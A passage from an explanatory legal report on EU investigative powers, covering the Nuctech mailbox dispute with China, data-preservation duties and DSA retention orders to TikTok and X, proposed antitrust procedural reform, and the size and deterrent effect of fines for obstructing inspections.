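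The Foreign Subsidies Regulation expressly gives inspectors access to information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". Regulation 1/2003 does not contain this phrase, and in competition cases the Commission claims the same access only in its explanatory note. A ruling on what "accessible" means would therefore not bind the Commission directly in a cartel case, but it would be hard to ignore. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) expects the case to affect general antitrust investigations and the EU's laws on digital markets and services. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) adds consumer protection and AI law to that list.

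### The request for 21 mailboxes

Commission inspectors searched Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands from 23 to 26 April 2024, with help from the two countries' competition authorities. This was the Commission's first surprise inspection under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. The inspectors asked for the mailboxes of several employees, all of them Chinese citizens. The subsidiaries refused access, saying the emails were on their parent company's servers in China, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court order highlights the European Commission's extensive dawn raid powers* (2024). The inspectors then asked for a legal hold (also called a litigation hold) on the mailboxes.

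The law firm representing Nuctech says there were 21 mailboxes. VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) describes them as archived "in tempore non suspecto", meaning before there was any suspicion. If that is right, Nuctech did not move the emails to China to hide them from the inspectors. Archiving might also have stopped employees in Europe from opening the emails, because an archived mailbox does not always stay connected to its owner's laptop.

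On 8 May the Commission told the subsidiaries by email that its requests still stood. It wanted the data by the start of the continued inspection in Brussels, which it later set for 27 May. On 29 May the subsidiaries sued, asking the General Court to annul the inspection decision, every later request and the legal holds (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-284/24*, 2024). They also asked the court to suspend all of these until it had ruled.

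The Commission began its search in Brussels the next day and held a second session in April 2025, according to the European Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068*. Each session took five working days. The Commission has not disclosed whether its officials had any of the 21 mailboxes by then, and it does not appear to have fined Nuctech for refusing.

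Nuctech relied on China's Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law and Law on Safeguarding State Secrets. It told the court that these laws prohibit disclosing certain data stored in China without the authorities' approval. Someone who discloses state secrets without approval can face up to seven years in prison.

Nuctech's ownership complicates this argument. The European Commission traces control of the company through the listed group Tsinghua Tongfang and the China National Nuclear Corporation to the Chinese government. Nuctech says it has "always operated independently" (Xinhua, *Chinese firm Nuctech, China business chamber criticize "unfair" EU foreign subsidy probes*, 2025). Even so, the government that would have to approve the disclosure ultimately owns the company and allegedly paid the subsidies that the emails might reveal.

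### Why the General Court refused to suspend the demands

A company that wants the court to suspend a Commission decision during a lawsuit must show that its case looks plausible, that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public's. On 12 August 2024, the General Court's president, Marc van der Woude, held that Nuctech met none of these conditions.

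Nuctech argued that international law does not let the Commission extend its investigation to another country's territory. The judge replied that EU competition law covers conduct anywhere in the world if it has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. He reasoned that the Commission must therefore be able to ask companies outside the EU for information. Otherwise, it could not enforce the law against them, and companies in the EU would have a reason to store their data elsewhere.

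The judgment he cited, in a case about the chipmaker Intel, concerned whether EU law applies to what a company does abroad. That does not establish that EU officials may collect evidence there. Countries have traditionally guarded the right to investigate on their own soil more closely than the right to regulate. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation reflects this by covering inspections outside the EU in a separate article, and Wolters Kluwer points out that these require the other country's cooperation. The Commission therefore needed China's help if opening a mailbox on a Chinese server counts as an inspection in China, but not if it counts as an inspection in Warsaw.

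The judge leaned towards Warsaw, mostly because Nuctech had said so little about its own systems. The subsidiaries claimed they had no access to the data but did not explain why, or even say that their employees' laptops could not open the mailboxes. They argued that the parent company had the data and should answer for it, and that the parent had to consider Chinese law.

A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* states that the Commission had addressed only Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries, but according to the European Commission, the inspection decision covered Tsinghua Tongfang and all the companies it controls. The parent was therefore also formally required to submit to the inspection, although in practice the Commission could reach it only through its subsidiaries.

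On the conflict with Chinese law, the judge held that the Commission's decision had to comply with EU law, not Chinese law. Nuctech had also left several gaps in its evidence:

- it had not shown that the Chinese laws applied to these emails, or that any mailbox contained a state secret;
- it had not shown that it had asked the Chinese authorities for permission, let alone that they had refused;
- it had not suggested another way of giving the Commission the information without breaking Chinese law.

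Because of these gaps, the judge also found that Nuctech had not shown it would suffer the harm it claimed. Nuctech feared for its reputation, but the Commission had never named the company. The press had identified it from statements by Nuctech and the Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels. Nuctech also feared losing contracts and paying fines in China, but a company can usually recover money later, and Nuctech had provided no figures on its finances. Prison would be a different kind of harm, but the judge saw no proof that complying would force anyone to commit a crime.

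In weighing the interests, the judge relied on Nuctech's choice to do business in the EU, where its employees used these mailboxes for their daily work. A company may store its emails wherever it likes, but it cannot use that freedom to keep them from the Commission. Otherwise, companies controlled from outside the EU would have an advantage over European ones, whose servers the inspectors can search. This is the Commission's best argument, and it does not depend on the Intel judgment.

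### What the interim rulings leave open

Nuctech appealed, and on 21 March 2025 the vice-president of the Court of Justice rejected the appeal because Nuctech had not shown that the matter was urgent. Nuctech had argued that China might fine it, suspend its business or revoke its licences, but the vice-president found that it had not provided enough evidence that this would cause irreparable damage. Its argument about possible prison sentences failed for the same reasons as before. Nuctech said it accepted the ruling with "disappointment but respect", according to Reuters' *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection*.

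Because a company must meet all three conditions, the vice-president did not need to consider whether Nuctech's case was plausible. He therefore neither endorsed nor rejected the General Court's view that the Commission can demand data from China. Skadden's title goes too far in announcing that an EU court has upheld this power. The General Court expressly left the question open for the main case. Its president decided without a hearing, on an application that gave three of Nuctech's five arguments only one sentence each.

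A&O Shearman expects Nuctech to lose the main case too. It also infers that Nuctech could have resisted the request if it had asked the Chinese authorities for permission and they had refused. That inference seems too optimistic. The judge cited Nuctech's failure to ask as one reason its evidence was inadequate, but he did not say that a refusal would excuse the company. He said that a company active in the EU cannot, in principle, rely on another country's rules to avoid EU law.

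Courts elsewhere have sometimes been more cautious. Skadden contrasts the order with rulings in the UK, where the Supreme Court limited the reach of the Serious Fraud Office in 2021.

### The hearing in April 2026

The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026, with more judges than usual. Crofts (2026) reports in *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* that Nuctech warned against EU interference in how companies structure their IT systems. The Commission's lawyers replied that companies active on the European market must follow its rules and not obstruct investigations into subsidies.

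VBB considers two questions new: whether archived emails on a parent company's server are "accessible" to a subsidiary, and whether the Commission's requests comply with international law. The answer to the first could depend on who can open the archive. It would be hard to call the archive inaccessible if an employee in Warsaw could open it with a normal login, but the subsidiary would have a better case if only an administrator in China could retrieve it. If the court accepted that distinction, however, a group could put emails out of the Commission's reach by having headquarters archive them and remove the local staff's access.

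The court could also avoid both questions by finding that Nuctech cannot challenge the follow-up demands for the mailboxes, a possibility the judges explored. The General Court's president had already noted that the inspection decision must be judged on what the Commission knew when it adopted it, a week before the first request for emails from China. If the follow-up demands cannot be challenged separately, Nuctech may have to keep refusing, wait for a fine and challenge that. The General Court left Nexans and Prysmian with the same unattractive option in 2012.

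The court had not ruled by mid-June, according to Simmons & Simmons, and no judgment appears to have followed since.

### China forbids anyone to assist

On 7 April 2026, a week before the hearing, China brought into force a regulation against improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, meaning attempts by foreign governments to apply their own laws to people or things in China. The Chinese Ministry of Justice first used it on 15 May, when it declared the Commission's cross-border measures in the Nuctech case improper and prohibited any organisation or individual from carrying them out or assisting with them. Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, notes that the prohibition applies to foreigners as well as Chinese companies.

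The ministry accused the Commission of "wantonly demanding extensive and unnecessary cross-border information" (Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues, 2026, *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified"*). China argues that the EU is breaking international law by forcing Chinese entities to hand over information they hold in China. The ministry also complained that the Commission had compelled Chinese banks to provide large amounts of unrelated information and was targeting Chinese companies. China's Ministry of Commerce had already concluded in January 2025 that the Commission's subsidy investigations were a barrier to trade and investment.

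Neither side has published the demands, so it is difficult to judge whether they were excessive. Twenty-one mailboxes do not seem like many for an investigation into a multinational, but the demand for the banks' records may have been excessive. China's objection to the method is stronger. The Commission did not go through the Chinese authorities, and the EU would probably object if Chinese officials visited a German company's Shanghai office and demanded emails from Munich. The EU also has its own blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws.

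The Commission could reply that asking China for help would be pointless when China is suspected of paying the subsidies, and that it asked Polish and Dutch companies for their own staff's work emails. According to Mei, the two sides disagree about whether jurisdiction depends on where the data is held or on which company controls it. Neither answer is obviously wrong, and the EU and China have no data-sharing agreement that would settle the matter.

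According to Laprévote and colleagues, anyone who defies the prohibition risks fines, trade restrictions, limits on transferring data out of China, and restrictions on entering or leaving the country. Chinese companies and citizens who suffer losses because someone complied with the Commission can sue that person in a Chinese court. Mei considers enforcement against EU-based entities without assets in China "largely symbolic". That may describe a small Polish IT contractor, but not Nuctech's subsidiaries, whose parent is in China, or an international law firm with an office in Beijing.

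China used the regulation again on 19 August 2026, when it issued a similar prohibition over the Commission's investigation of JD.com, an online retailer that wants to buy the German electronics group Ceconomy, according to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026). JD.com had itself notified the Commission of the deal, so a ban on supplying information could hurt the company it is supposed to protect.

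### Preserving data under conflicting orders

If Nuctech withholds the mailboxes, the Commission can fine it for obstruction and impose daily penalties until it complies. If it hands them over, China can punish the company and perhaps individual employees. The only solution Mei finds in either legal system is an article of the Chinese regulation that lets a company apply for an exemption.

The prohibition fixes one weakness in Nuctech's case, which was that in 2024 it could not show that China objected to the disclosure. But the prohibition came a month after the hearing and two years after the inspection, so it probably cannot affect whether the inspection decision was lawful. It could matter more if Nuctech has to contest a fine, although the Commission would probably ask whether Nuctech had applied for the exemption, and a court might give little weight to a state-owned company's reliance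 on a ban from its owner.

The legal conflict is sharpest when a company must hand data over, but until May 2026 it could have preserved the data without much difficulty. The General Court's president observed that Nuctech could break the Chinese laws it cited only by disclosing the emails without permission. A legal hold discloses nothing, because the emails stay on the same server in China. Nuctech nevertheless challenged the legal holds along with the other requests. If Nuctech let the emails disappear while the courts considered the case, the Commission could not obtain them even after winning.

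The new prohibition makes even a legal hold risky, because imposing one at the Commission's request could count as assisting with its measures. The Chinese ministry complained about demands for information, so one can reasonably argue that merely keeping emails is still allowed. A cautious company could also impose the hold for its own reasons, since it may need the emails to defend itself.

The Commission would still struggle to verify a hold in China. In Prague, its inspector watched an employee change the passwords and later read the log file. From Warsaw, inspectors can only ask the parent company whether the hold is in place, and any log files that could prove it are on the parent's servers. Nuctech could in theory give the Commission only a hash value for each mailbox, which would expose any later changes. But the hash values would not show whether anyone had deleted emails beforehand,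 and China might consider even providing hash values to be assistance.

The Commission can decide a subsidy case on the facts it has, so it may not need the mailboxes to rule against Nuctech. It cannot do this in a cartel case, where it must prove the infringement. A cartel member whose emails are out of reach on a foreign server could therefore gain more than Nuctech by refusing to hand them over, even if it is fined for obstruction.

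## Ordering a company to keep data without a raid

The Commission requested legal holds from Nuctech as part of an inspection. Regulation 1/2003 gives it no separate power to issue a preservation order, a formal instruction to keep specified data. The Commission has this power over the largest online platforms under another law, and in January 2026 used it to order the preservation of data about Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X. It is considering whether it should have the same power in competition cases.

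### What Qualcomm had to keep

Competition law requires companies to preserve evidence even without an order. The Qualcomm judgments, which the Commission cites for the duty to preserve data after a raid, concerned written requests for information rather than a raid.

Icera, a smaller chipmaker, complained about Qualcomm in April 2010. The Commission sent its first request on 7 June 2010 and eventually focused on whether Qualcomm had sold chips below cost to drive Icera out of the market. In March 2017 the Commission demanded detailed price and cost data, some of it eight years old, and threatened a penalty of €580,000 for each day of delay. Qualcomm objected that it had no legal duty to keep financial records for more than three and a half years. To answer, it had to search about 25,000 pages in an outside storage facility.

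In *Qualcomm and Qualcomm Europe v Commission* (2019), the General Court accepted that the Commission normally cannot demand documents that a company no longer has and no longer needs to keep. But it held that every company has a general duty of care to maintain its files so that it can retrieve details of its activities, partly in case of legal proceedings. From the Commission's first request at the latest, Qualcomm had to act "with greater diligence" and take all appropriate measures to preserve "such evidence as might reasonably be available". Qualcomm could not use disorganised files as an excuse, because that would give companies a reason to keep their files disorganised.

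Qualcomm pointed out on appeal that the Commission had not asked about prices and costs until July 2013, and had not told the company until July 2014 that the case was now about selling below cost. It is hard to see how Qualcomm could have known in 2010 which records to keep. The Court of Justice's *Qualcomm, Inc. and Qualcomm Europe, Inc. v European Commission* (2021) did not settle this. According to the judgment, the General Court had "made no finding" on a possible obligation to maintain data, but had held that Qualcomm must preserve evidence from June 2010. The two are consistent only if the duty is to keep what still exists once an investigation has begun, rather than to build an archive in advance.

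That reading still leaves the start, scope and end of the duty unclear. The duty applied "at least from" the first request, so it might start earlier, for example when a company hears of a complaint. Its scope is vague because an investigation can change direction, as Qualcomm's did. Neither court said when the duty ends. Qualcomm's case was in its seventh year when the Commission demanded the price data, so a cautious company would keep everything until the Commission closes the file, and probably until any appeals are over.

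The penalty for losing the data is also unclear. Qualcomm had kept the records and answered the questions, so neither court had to consider what happens when a company has lost them. During an inspection, the Commission can treat deleted data as incomplete records, as it did with IFF. Outside an inspection, it would probably have to show that the company answered a written request incompletely. A company that truthfully replies that it no longer has a document could argue that its answer is complete.

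### Retention orders to TikTok and X

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. The Commission itself enforces the strictest rules, which apply to services that at least 10% of the EU population visits each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission order such a service to keep all documents the Commission considers necessary to assess compliance. The Commission calls this a retention order. It can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for intentionally or negligently breaching one. The ceiling is the same as for obstructing an inspection, but the law explicitly lists the breach of a retention order.

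On 5 December 2024, between the two planned rounds of Romania's presidential election, the Commission ordered TikTok to "freeze and preserve" data on the risks its service could pose to elections and civic discourse (European Commission, *Commission, online platforms and civil society increase monitoring during Romanian elections*, 2024). According to Euronews (2024), the order covered internal documents on TikTok's recommender system, which selects the videos each user sees, and on deliberate manipulation and paid political promotion.

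Euronews also reported that the order applied from 24 November 2024 to 31 March 2025. The order was issued 11 days after that start date, so the dates more likely describe which elections it covered, including Germany's, than when TikTok had to comply. The order could not recover any data TikTok might have deleted in those 11 days.

Within two weeks, the Commission opened formal proceedings over TikTok's handling of election risks, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). It does not appear to have decided that case. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* reports that the Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 concerned addictive design.

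The Commission's retention order to X of 17 January 2025 was part of an investigation that began in December 2023. The order concerned future changes to X's recommender system and ran until 31 December 2025, as described in JURIST's *European Commission requests information from X under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission also asked X for documents on the system by 15 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system*.

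X therefore had to keep documents written after the order. Inspectors in a raid copy only what exists that day, so they would have to return after every change to the algorithm. An order to keep future records works better than a raid for software that engineers constantly change.

The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone for breaching a retention order. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for breaching transparency rules, including through the misleading design of its "blue checkmark" for verified accounts, according to LexisNexis. It later fined Temu for an inadequate risk assessment.

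### The Grok order

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. On 8 January 2026 the Commission announced that X must keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year.

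The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called this an extension of the 2025 order and summarised it as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them", according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as a preventive measure. The Commission opened one on 26 January. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to its platform.

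The investigation was still open in early December 2026, a few weeks before the order was due to expire. The law sets no deadline for ending such proceedings, as the Commission noted when it opened the TikTok case, so an order with a fixed end date can easily expire before the investigation ends. The Commission can extend an order, but it has to do so before the order expires. The 2025 order ran to 31 December, and the Commission announced the extension eight days later. It may have adopted the extension before announcing it, but if not, X was under no retention order for a week while the images were spreading.

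It is also unclear whether the end date means X can delete everything on 1 January 2027 or must still keep whatever it created before then. The answer is presumably in the order, which the Commission has not published. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025) describes enforcement of the Digital Services Act as "substantially opaque" because so few of the legal documents are public.

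The order's scope is a bigger problem. Read literally, "all internal documents and data relating to Grok" could include every conversation with the chatbot, its training data and every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters). But Article 72 mentions only "documents" when it covers retention. It mentions databases and algorithms separately, as things the Commission can ask to access and have explained. X could therefore argue that a checkpoint is not a document. If X then deleted the version of the model that produced the images, the Commission could still read the engineers' notes about it but could no longer test it.

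X might also dispute which company has to comply. A retention order binds the provider of the platform, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops Grok. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have covered it in its annual risk reports. None of X's three reports did, and X may interpret a retention order as narrowly as it interpreted its reporting duty.

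The Commission could check that X is keeping the Grok data, since Article 72 also allows it to demand access to a provider's databases and to appoint outside experts and auditors. It has not said whether it has done either.

The question of who must comply would be simpler for ChatGPT. According to Peers, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, so it can now send a retention order directly to ChatGPT's provider. The documents would still have to be relevant to the provider's duties under the Digital Services Act.

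### Preservation orders in competition cases

The Commission completed an evaluation of Regulation 1/2003 in September 2024 and concluded that tools designed for paper files were losing effectiveness. In July 2025 it asked for comments on possible changes. The European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* lists three options for its investigative powers, which it could combine:

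- a "self-standing" power to order the preservation of digital and physical information;
- inspections that no longer depend on entering premises, and that cover all business records wherever they are stored;
- a power to summon people for questioning.

The consultation closed in October 2025 with 75 responses, and the Commission published a summary on 19 February 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids*, supporters of preservation orders argued that they would be less intrusive than raids, provide more legal certainty and allow more targeted data collection. Critics questioned whether the Commission needs them, since case law already requires companies to preserve evidence.

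The critics' point is not very convincing, given how little the Qualcomm judgments settle. An order can name the systems, employees and dates it covers, so the company no longer has to guess what to keep. But this works only if the new law makes the order exhaustive. Otherwise, the company would have to comply with the order and still preserve everything else that "might reasonably be available".

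Cost is a more serious objection. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) reports that the companies that responded fear extra IT spending and administrative work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, predicts in its *Comments to the European Commission on the Revision of EU Antitrust Procedures* that the costs will probably far outweigh the benefits, but gives no figures. The cost depends heavily on the type of data. A litigation hold on 20 mailboxes is routine, but a database that constantly overwrites its entries has to be copied repeatedly, and the company has to pay to store every copy.

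Mayer Brown's *A new dawn for dawn raids* (2026), which summarises a panel discussion that included a Commission official, warns that overly wide orders could burden businesses disproportionately. The Grok order, at least as the Commission has publicly described it, shows how wide an order can be. Officials who do not yet know what they are looking for will be tempted to write "all documents", which would remove an order's main advantage over the Qualcomm duty.

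Some respondents also asked how the orders would apply to data outside the EU. Orders for such data would raise the same difficulty as the legal holds in the Nuctech case, which are risky to carry out because of China's prohibition.

### Inspections without a visit

The second option would allow the Commission to search a company's data without visiting its premises. At present, an inspection has to begin at the premises, even if it ends in Brussels. McCann FitzGerald explains that when inspectors arrive, the staff may be working from home and the data may be in the cloud. Some national authorities began experimenting with remote inspections as early as 2021.

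Respondents wanted at least the same safeguards as in an ordinary inspection, including a formal decision, a defined scope, access to lawyers and protection of privileged documents. Some expected savings on time and travel, while others thought the costs would only shift.

Mayer Brown says of remote inspections that "nobody wants them". The firm's main concern is the difference between searching a data set that the company has copied and searching a live system directly. Lawyers can follow an inspector around an office, but following one who is logged in from Brussels is much harder. The Commission would also have nobody on site to collect a phone or watch an administrator block an account. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission seems to prefer continued inspections.

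The rule on storage location may be the more useful part of this option. It would put into the regulation a claim the Commission now makes only in its explanatory note. It would not settle whether international law permits the Commission to collect data in another country, which Nuctech disputes.

The Commission originally aimed to publish a draft of the new rules in the third quarter of 2026, and McCann FitzGerald estimated on that basis that they could apply in 2028 at the earliest. By June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, a draft was not expected until the first half of 2027, and it was unclear whether the Commission would consult the public on the actual text.

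The Commission has named Article 103 of the Treaty as the law's legal basis. That article requires the Council only to consult the European Parliament, which might take less time than getting both institutions to approve the law, as McCann FitzGerald assumed would be necessary.

### The loss of surprise

A company that receives a preservation order learns what the Commission is interested in while it still holds every copy of its data. It also learns this in a raid, but by then the inspectors are in the building and can start collecting phones, blocking accounts and copying drives. If IFF had received only a letter, the Commission might not have looked at its employee's phone for months, and by then the traces of the deletion and the backup could both have disappeared.

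Surprise mattered less with TikTok and X because the events were already public. The Commission had condemned the Grok images three days before it announced the order, so X already knew officials were interested. Documents about a recommender system or a chatbot are also hard to destroy, since many engineers have copies and need them for their work. In a cartel case, by contrast, the evidence may be a single chat between two sales managers who both have a strong motive to delete it.

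The Commission could avoid some of this risk by choosing when to send an order and to whom. At the end of a raid, an order could cover data that the inspectors had no time to copy. Before a raid, the Commission could send an order to a cloud provider that stores the suspect's data and has no reason to delete it, if the law also required the provider to keep the order secret. The Commission's 2025 options do not specify who could receive an order or whether it could be confidential.

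The Commission could also require a list of the preserved files and their hash values within a day or two. As with Nuctech's mailboxes, this would not reveal earlier deletions. If members of a secret cartel first learned of an investigation from preservation orders, they might well delete more evidence than the orders saved.

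## How large the fines are and whether they deter obstruction

Most companies under inspection could destroy some evidence, so the Commission relies on the fine to deter them. When it fined E.ON, it wrote that breaking a seal "cannot pay off" (quoted by Jones Day). Whether it pays off depends on the size of the obstruction fine, the chance that inspectors notice, and the cartel fine that the missing evidence would have supported.

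### The Commission's four separate fines

Since Regulation 1/2003 took effect, the Commission appears to have fined four companies separately for obstructing a competition inspection.

| Company | Conduct | Year | Fine | Share of turnover | Intent or negligence | Reduction for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON | Broken seal | 2008 | €38 million | 0.14% | At least negligent | None |
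| Suez Environnement | Broken seal | 2011 | €8 million | Not stated | Unintentional, according to the company | Yes, size not stated |
| EPH | Email account reopened, incoming mail diverted | 2012 | €2.5 million | 0.25% | One act negligent, one intentional | Some credit, size not stated |
| IFF | WhatsApp messages deleted | 2024 | €15.9 million | 0.15% | Intentional | 50%, from 0.30% |

None of the known final percentages exceeds a quarter of the 1% ceiling. Before IFF's reduction, the rates rise with intent, from 0.14% for E.ON to 0.25% for EPH and 0.30% for IFF. But they also rise with time, and Eurofield's starting rate was 0.3% without a finding of intent, so they do not establish that the Commission imposes higher fines for deliberate obstruction. The amounts in euros mostly reflect the size of the company.

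The four fines total €64.4 million. The Commission imposed more than €42 billion in fines under Regulation 1/2003 between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). Separate fines for obstructing inspections therefore made up about 0.15% of the total.

### When obstruction raises the cartel fine

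The Commission can instead treat obstruction as an aggravating circumstance and increase the fine for the cartel itself. Plesner's *Uptick in fines for obstruction of dawn raids* lists three such cases, on industrial bags, professional videotapes and Dutch bitumen. All three inspections took place in 2002, when a separate fine for obstruction could not exceed €5,000, so the Commission had little reason to impose one.

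In the videotape case, inspectors visited premises of Sony, Fuji and Maxell on 28 and 29 May 2002. At Sony, someone refused to answer questions and documents were destroyed. The European Commission raised Sony's fine by 30% for the two incidents, according to its *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 20 listopada 2007 r* (2008), the Polish version of the official summary. Sony called the incidents regrettable but denied that they amounted to obstruction or had any material impact on the investigation, according to the broadcasting news site 4rfv.

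In the bitumen case, the road builder Koninklijke Wegenbouw Stevin (KWS) refused to submit to the inspection, so the inspectors had to call in the Dutch competition authority and the police. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 September 2006* (2007) added 10% to KWS's fine for the refusal and 50% for its leading role in the cartel. KWS challenged the fine in both EU courts and lost its final appeal in the Court of Justice's *Koninklijke Wegenbouw Stevin v Commission* (2013).

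The summaries give percentages but not the cost of the obstruction in euros, which one can work out from the final fines:

- KWS's fine of €27.36 million implies a basic amount of €17.1 million, so refusing the inspection cost it about €1.7 million.
- Sony's fine of €47.19 million implies a basic amount of €33 million, raised by 30% for obstruction and then by another 10% for deterrence. Without the obstruction, Sony would have paid €36.3 million, or about €10.9 million less.

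The destroyed documents alone do not seem to explain Sony's larger percentage. The Commission added only 10% to the fine of Bischof + Klein, a German maker of industrial bags, even though an employee had ignored the inspectors' repeated warnings and destroyed a document they had already selected.

Bischof + Klein had sent a copy of the document soon after the inspection and argued that the incident had made no difference. The European Commission replied that nobody could guarantee the copy matched the original, and that the deliberate obstruction was enough in any case. It took the same position on restored data in IFF's case almost 19 years later.

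The 10% increase for Bischof + Klein raised the basic amount by €10.5 million to €115.5 million. But the fines on the whole group could not exceed 10% of its turnover, or about €44 million. The basic amount was already far above that limit before the increase, so destroying the document did not increase the group's total fine. A separate obstruction fine under today's rules could have added as much as €4.4 million.

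Increasing the cartel fine has a more basic weakness as a deterrent, because the Commission can do so only if it proves the cartel. A company that destroys the decisive evidence therefore escapes both the fine and the increase. The increase also bears little relation to the company's size, because the Commission calculates a cartel fine starting from sales of the product concerned, as the European Commission explains. A separate fine avoids both problems. The Commission never brought a cartel case against EPH, for example, so it had no cartel fine to increase.

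### Fines from national authorities

National authorities enforce the same competition rules and have fined companies for obstructing their own inspections. Their early fines could be tiny. The Dutch authority, then called the NMa, found that six parts of KWS had refused to cooperate with its investigations in April 2002. It fined the company €27,000, the maximum of €4,500 for each part. That sum would have been negligible for a large construction company.

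Several later cases involve WhatsApp. In 2019 the Dutch authority fined a company whose employees had deleted messages and left chat groups during an inspection. Baker McKenzie's *Europe* gives the amount as €1.84 million, while Clifford Chance's *€15.9 million for deleting compromising WhatsApp messages during an antitrust inspection* gives €1.89 million. In 2023 the Polish authority imposed fines of €2.4 million in a case involving the local subsidiary of a Swiss coffee machine supplier and a household appliance retailer. Employees of the two companies had deleted their chats with each other when they learned of an inspection.

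In September 2026 the Romanian authority fined Philips more than 5 million lei (about $1.1 million) after a staff member uninstalled WhatsApp from a device, according to MLex's *Philips fined in Romania for obstructing antitrust dawn raid* (2026). The authority had carried out the inspection only that July, whereas the Commission took more than 15 months to fine IFF.

The Dutch company received a 20% reduction in its fine for reporting the deletions itself and providing further incriminating evidence. The Commission reduced IFF's fine by 50%, partly because IFF agreed to a formal cooperation procedure, although it had admitted the deletion only after inspectors found it. A company that expects to halve its fine by confessing after detection has less reason to confess earlier.

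The Czech authority came much closer to the maximum with Beryko, a company it was investigating over the distribution of Xiaomi products. One executive refused to hand over his phone, and the other handed over a phone and laptop with relevant data deleted or changed. Someone also secretly deleted much of an employee's work mailbox, and the company withheld the backups. The authority set the fine at CZK 22.5 million (about €0.9 million), close to 1% of turnover. The Office for the Protection of Competition's *The fine for obstruction of on-site inspection of Beryko is confirmed* (2023) says the fine was this high because the managing directors and shareholders had ordered the obstruction themselves. Beryko withdrew its appeal.

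In France, the engineering consultancy Akka paid €900,000 in 2019 over a broken seal and interference with an employee's email. Plesner reports that the French authority fined the food group Loste the same amount in 2024 because its representatives lied about whether the head of the group was in the building. The Greek authority fined the energy company Motor Oil Hellas €9.2 million for keeping inspectors out of the chief executive's office, although the authority seems to have dropped the underlying case. The company has contested the fine, arguing that the office was private property.

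The largest recent fine comes from outside the EU. In 2025 Türkiye fined the retailer BIM $36 million for deleting data, according to A&O Shearman's *Spotlight on procedural compliance*. Hungary set a national record when it fined a Volvo subsidiary $619,000 for an apparent delay in providing encryption keys.

### When destroying evidence pays

Suppose a cartel member has a yearly turnover of €10 billion. The Commission can fine it up to €100 million for obstruction and up to €1 billion for the cartel. Assume for now that the company cares only about fines, that inspectors always notice destroyed evidence, and that each fine would be the maximum.

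If the company destroys evidence, it pays €100 million for certain. In return, it lowers the chance of the €1 billion fine. A reduction from 80% to 70% saves it €100 million on average, so it breaks even. Destroying evidence pays if it lowers the chance of a cartel fine by more than 10 percentage points. In general:

minimum reduction in the chance of a cartel fine = obstruction fine ÷ cartel fine

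Turnover cancels out, so the result is the same whatever the company's size. At E.ON's rate of 0.14%, the obstruction fine would be €14 million and the threshold would be only 1.4 points. A single chat or folder could plausibly be worth more than that.

The Commission seldom imposes the maximum cartel fine, however. The next table gives the threshold, in percentage points, for smaller cartel fines.

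| Obstruction fine (share of turnover) | Cartel fine of 10% | Cartel fine of 2% | Cartel fine of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (E.ON) | 1.4 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.30% (IFF before its reduction) | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| 1% (the ceiling) | 10 | 50 | 100 |

A company whose cartel fine would be 1% of its turnover could never gain by destroying evidence if it faced the maximum obstruction fine. Obstruction fines therefore deter a diversified company with a cartel in one small product line much more than they deter a company whose whole business is the cartel.

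IFF paid €15.9 million for the deletion and €81.9 million for the cartel. On those amounts, the deletion would have had to lower the chance of a cartel fine by 19 percentage points to be worthwhile. But this overstates the deterrent, because IFF's cartel fine had already been reduced for leniency and settlement. IFF also could not have known the final amount in March 2023, when the ceiling was roughly €1 billion.

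The calculation is different if the Commission increases the cartel fine instead of imposing a separate one. Suppose the chance of a cartel fine is 80%. With a 30% increase, as for Sony, destroying evidence lowers the expected fine if it brings that chance below about 62%. With a 10% increase, as for KWS, the chance only has to fall below about 73%. If the cartel fine is already at its ceiling, as with Bischof + Klein, the Commission cannot increase it, so any reduction in that chance is enough.

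Daily penalties do not help much once a document has been destroyed, because the company can no longer comply with an order to hand it over. They are more useful when a company refuses to open a locked room. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, they could reach about €1.4 million a day, which is a good reason to comply.

### Undetected deletion, damages and leniency

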